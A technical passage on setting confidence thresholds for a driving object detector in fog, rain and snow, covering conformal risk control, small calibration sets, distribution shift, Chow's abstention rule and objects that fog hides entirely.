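Taylor and colleagues tested whether a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can keep the average share of objects missed per image within 20%. They used the object detector YOLOv8x without retraining it. Their test images came from DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs (256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in blowing sand and 203 in snow), and from BDD100K, a much larger set of driving images that they sorted by weather and time of day. They counted a labelled object as missed if no predicted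 box above the threshold matched it.

### Conformal risk control

The thresholds came from a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced. It uses labelled calibration images to bound the average loss on future images. The loss can be any measure of error between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold falls, such as the share of objects missed. For a target α, the procedure is:

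1. Run the detector on n calibration images and keep every box, however low its score.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the loss in each image and average it over the images.
3. Calculate the highest average allowed, (α(n + 1) − 1)/n.
4. Choose the highest threshold whose average loss stays within that limit.

The limit is below α to leave room for the next image, in which the detector might miss everything. Suppose α = 10% and there are 199 calibration images. The next image brings the total to 200, so the losses can total at most 20. The next image could have a loss of 1, which leaves 19 for the calibration images, an average of about 9.5%. If the detector misses 9.8% on the calibration images at a threshold of 0.30 and 9.3% at 0.25, the procedure must reject 0.30 but can accept 0.25.

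With 9 calibration images, their losses plus the next image's loss can total at most 1. The next image's loss alone could be 1, so the detector cannot miss any object in the nine. With 8 images, the limit on the total calibration loss is negative, so no threshold qualifies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes a limit above zero, which at this target requires at least 10 images.

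The proof requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Images drawn at random from one large pool satisfy this. The new image is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so if the threshold were fitted to all of them, the new image's expected loss would be their average loss, which is at most α. The threshold actually chosen is at least as cautious, because the procedure assigns the new image the maximum possible loss.

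This guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets and new images. The miss rate can exceed α for a particular calibration set, and certainly can for a particular image.

### Miss rates and false detections

Taylor and colleagues repeatedly split the images of each condition at random into a calibration half and a test half.

| Threshold | Test images | Objects missed | False detections per image |
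|---|---|---|---|
| One for all weather | DAWN, fog | 25.1% | – |
| One for each kind of weather | DAWN, all four kinds | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| Calibrated on clear days | BDD100K, night | 28–36% | – |
| One for each condition | BDD100K, night | Within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

In fog, the single threshold exceeded the 20% miss-rate budget in 98% of 200 splits. It could still meet the budget overall because miss rates were lower in the other three kinds of weather, averaging about 18% if all 889 DAWN images together averaged 20%. Separate thresholds fixed this, giving miss rates just under 20%. These results agree with Angelopoulos and colleagues' bounds, which put the expected miss rate between 18.4% and 20% for about 128 calibration images, roughly half of DAWN's foggy ones.

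At night, the method produces up to 117 false detections per image, far more than a car could brake for. The miss budget is set in advance and places no limit on false detections, so a program that drew boxes everywhere would meet any such budget.

A 20% budget for missed objects is also loose for a safety function, and it covers all object types together. The detector could stay within it while missing more than 20% of pedestrians if it did better on cars.

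### Too few foggy images

Dense fog is rare, and the formula shows what that costs. These are the highest average losses it allows on the calibration images:

| Calibration images | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 11.1% |
| 13 | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| 128 | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| 199 | 9.5% | 19.6% |

The row for 13 images matches a real dataset. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) excluded the 13 foggy images in BDD100K's validation set because they were too few to be representative. In Taylor and colleagues' data, YOLOv8x misses 11–18% of objects however low the threshold is set, so even the 20% target might be unachievable with 13 images.

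Frames from one drive show the same road, traffic and weather. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, therefore argue that whole recordings should count as the independent units unless someone shows that the frames are independent. A thousand frames from one foggy morning could then count for little more than one. They also want a guarantee that holds with 95% probability for the calibration set actually collected. Selecting a threshold for a 1% error limit then takes at least 299 independent units with no errors. Conformal risk control could start at 99, because it limits only the average error across possible calibration sets. The validation set of nuScenes, a driving dataset, has about 6,000 frames but only 150 recorded scenes, 24 of them in daytime rain.

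### Denser fog, or the wrong weather label

If the fog is denser than in the calibration images, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves a lemma which implies that, if the calibration images are independent of the new one, the expected loss can exceed α by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two conditions give to any event, and it runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. With a distance of 0.1, a 20% bound rises to 30%. Light and dense fog look so different that the distance is probably close to 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The actual miss rate may rise much less, but measuring it requires labelled images from the denser fog.

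A system that uses a different threshold for each weather condition must also identify the weather. Suppose that in fog, the fog threshold misses 20% of objects and the clear-weather threshold misses 35%. If the system mistakes fog for clear weather a quarter of the time, the miss rate in fog rises to about 24%. Taylor and colleagues' weather estimators, which used only the camera, could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. Using the lowest threshold whenever the weather is in doubt would keep the miss rate within its limit but produce more false detections.

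Patel and Jung tested a lidar detector in rain using thresholds set in clear weather. The detector rejects uncertain detections to limit the share of accepted detections that are wrong. With a threshold chosen for a 10% limit, wrong detections made up 9% of those accepted in clear weather and 17% in rain. The area under the ROC curve rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. The transferred thresholds that were shown to meet a 1% limit did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. These results treat frames as independent. When recordings were treated as the independent units instead, there was not enough evidence to tell whether any limit was exceeded.

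Some methods try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration data that resemble current conditions. Farinhas and colleagues weight recent examples more heavily. In a simulation with two abrupt changes and a 20% target, this cut the average miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%. When nothing had changed, the method was more cautious than necessary, with a miss rate of 18.1% against 19.1% without the weighting. Their bound also contains a distance term that is usually unknown, and the method needs correct labels for recent examples, which a car entering a fog bank does not have.

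Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, need only unlabelled images from the new conditions. Their classifier outputs a set of categories that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They reweight 300 labelled clean images using 300 unlabelled corrupted ones. On ImageNet-C, with its 1,000 categories, the better of their two variants gave these averages:

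| Severity | Right answer in set, uncorrected | Categories in set | Right answer in set, reweighted | Categories in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 94.8% | 29 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 93.5% | 123 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 84.0% | 266 |

The correction works, but a set of 266 categories is almost uninformative. Better weights would not shrink the sets, which averaged 339 categories even with ideal calibration for severity 5. This classifier cannot give a more specific answer on such images without overstating its confidence.

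A third approach needs no weather label. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, trained a small network on a person detector's internal signals. From the signals for one image, it predicts how many people the detector would find, and how many false detections it would make, at every threshold. They used 17 artificial degradations. The best threshold ranged from about 0.27 on clean images to 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0.641 with a fixed threshold to 0.660, the same score as a system given the true degradation. The method does this well from a single image, but it has no statistical guarantee. The best fixed threshold for each degradation, chosen using the test labels, reached only 0.662, so there was little to gain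 from any choice of threshold.

### Chow's rule

A designer can also assign a penalty to each kind of error and choose the action with the lowest expected penalty. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 applied this to abstention, with the rule that a classifier should answer only when the expected penalty for an error is below the penalty for not answering. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for abstaining, the classifier should answer when its highest probability exceeds 1 − c, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out for any number of categories. With c = 0.2, it answers above 80%, the same threshold that Kang and colleagues' rewards produced.

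Suppose a car can either drive on or slow down, with a penalty of 5 units for slowing down and 1,000 for driving on when there is an unseen pedestrian. Driving on then has the lower expected penalty only if the chance of a pedestrian is below 0.5%.

| Image | Reported chance of a person | True chance | Calculated cost of driving on | True cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of an empty road | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | Drive on |
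| Useless image, calibrated classifier | 3% | 3% | 30 | 30 | Slow down |
| Useless image, overconfident classifier | 0.1% | 3% | 1 | 30 | Drive on |

The second row is the earlier "no person, 97%" output. A plain 95% confidence threshold would have accepted it, but the rule that includes the losses slows the car down. In the third row, that rule picks an action with an expected loss of 30 when one with an expected loss of 5 was available, because it can only use the probability it is given.

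*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. That is true but a little harsh, because the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off the probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the cut-off is 80%, mistaking 88% for 96% changes nothing. Fog matters because it can make the error large enough to put the estimate on the wrong side of the cut-off. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) describes the alternative of training a separate function to decide when to abstain, though that function would presumably still need foggy examples to learn from.

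Taylor and colleagues apply the same reasoning to single boxes. Their setting λ is the number of false detections a user would accept to avoid one miss. Dropping a box that has probability p of being real costs λp on average, and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the cheaper choice is to keep it when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. A second model, trained on 21,831 BDD100K images, estimates p. Its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on other BDD100K images, but in DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes near the cut-off were real. As in the table's last row, the model understated the chance that something was there, so the rule would drop some boxes worth keeping.

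Separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no gain on this measure, with a weighted total of misses and false detections 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. They could still meet the miss budget because a fixed budget lowers the threshold in hard conditions however many false detections result. A fixed exchange rate between the two errors stops lowering it once the added false detections outweigh the misses avoided. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guaranteed miss budget to the λ rule but have not yet tested this.

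Chow's rule does not need trustworthy probabilities if the threshold is set by counting errors on labelled images. Gogulapati (2026) did this in *ShiftGuard* for a small image classifier that was wrong on 7.1% of its test images. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit on errors among the answers given, the best of the five scores tested let the classifier answer 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. With 250 calibration images, two of the scores could not certify the limit. All the images were clean, so the guarantee does not extend to fog.

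### Objects that left no trace

All these rules choose among the boxes the detector proposes. Taylor and colleagues kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, and 11–18% of labelled objects still had no matching box. None of the rules can therefore keep this detector's miss rate to 10% on those images, however many are available for calibration. A better detector might find some of the missed objects.

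Neither a better detector nor a lower threshold helps where fog has removed all the information about an object. If images with a hidden pedestrian have the same distribution of pixel values, including noise, as images without one, their scores also have the same distribution. A threshold low enough to flag 90% of the hidden pedestrians would then also flag 90% of the equivalent empty spots.

The miss rates exclude such pedestrians because nobody could label them, as was also the case in the lidar and radar datasets. The 20% budget is therefore a share of only the objects that an annotator could still see.
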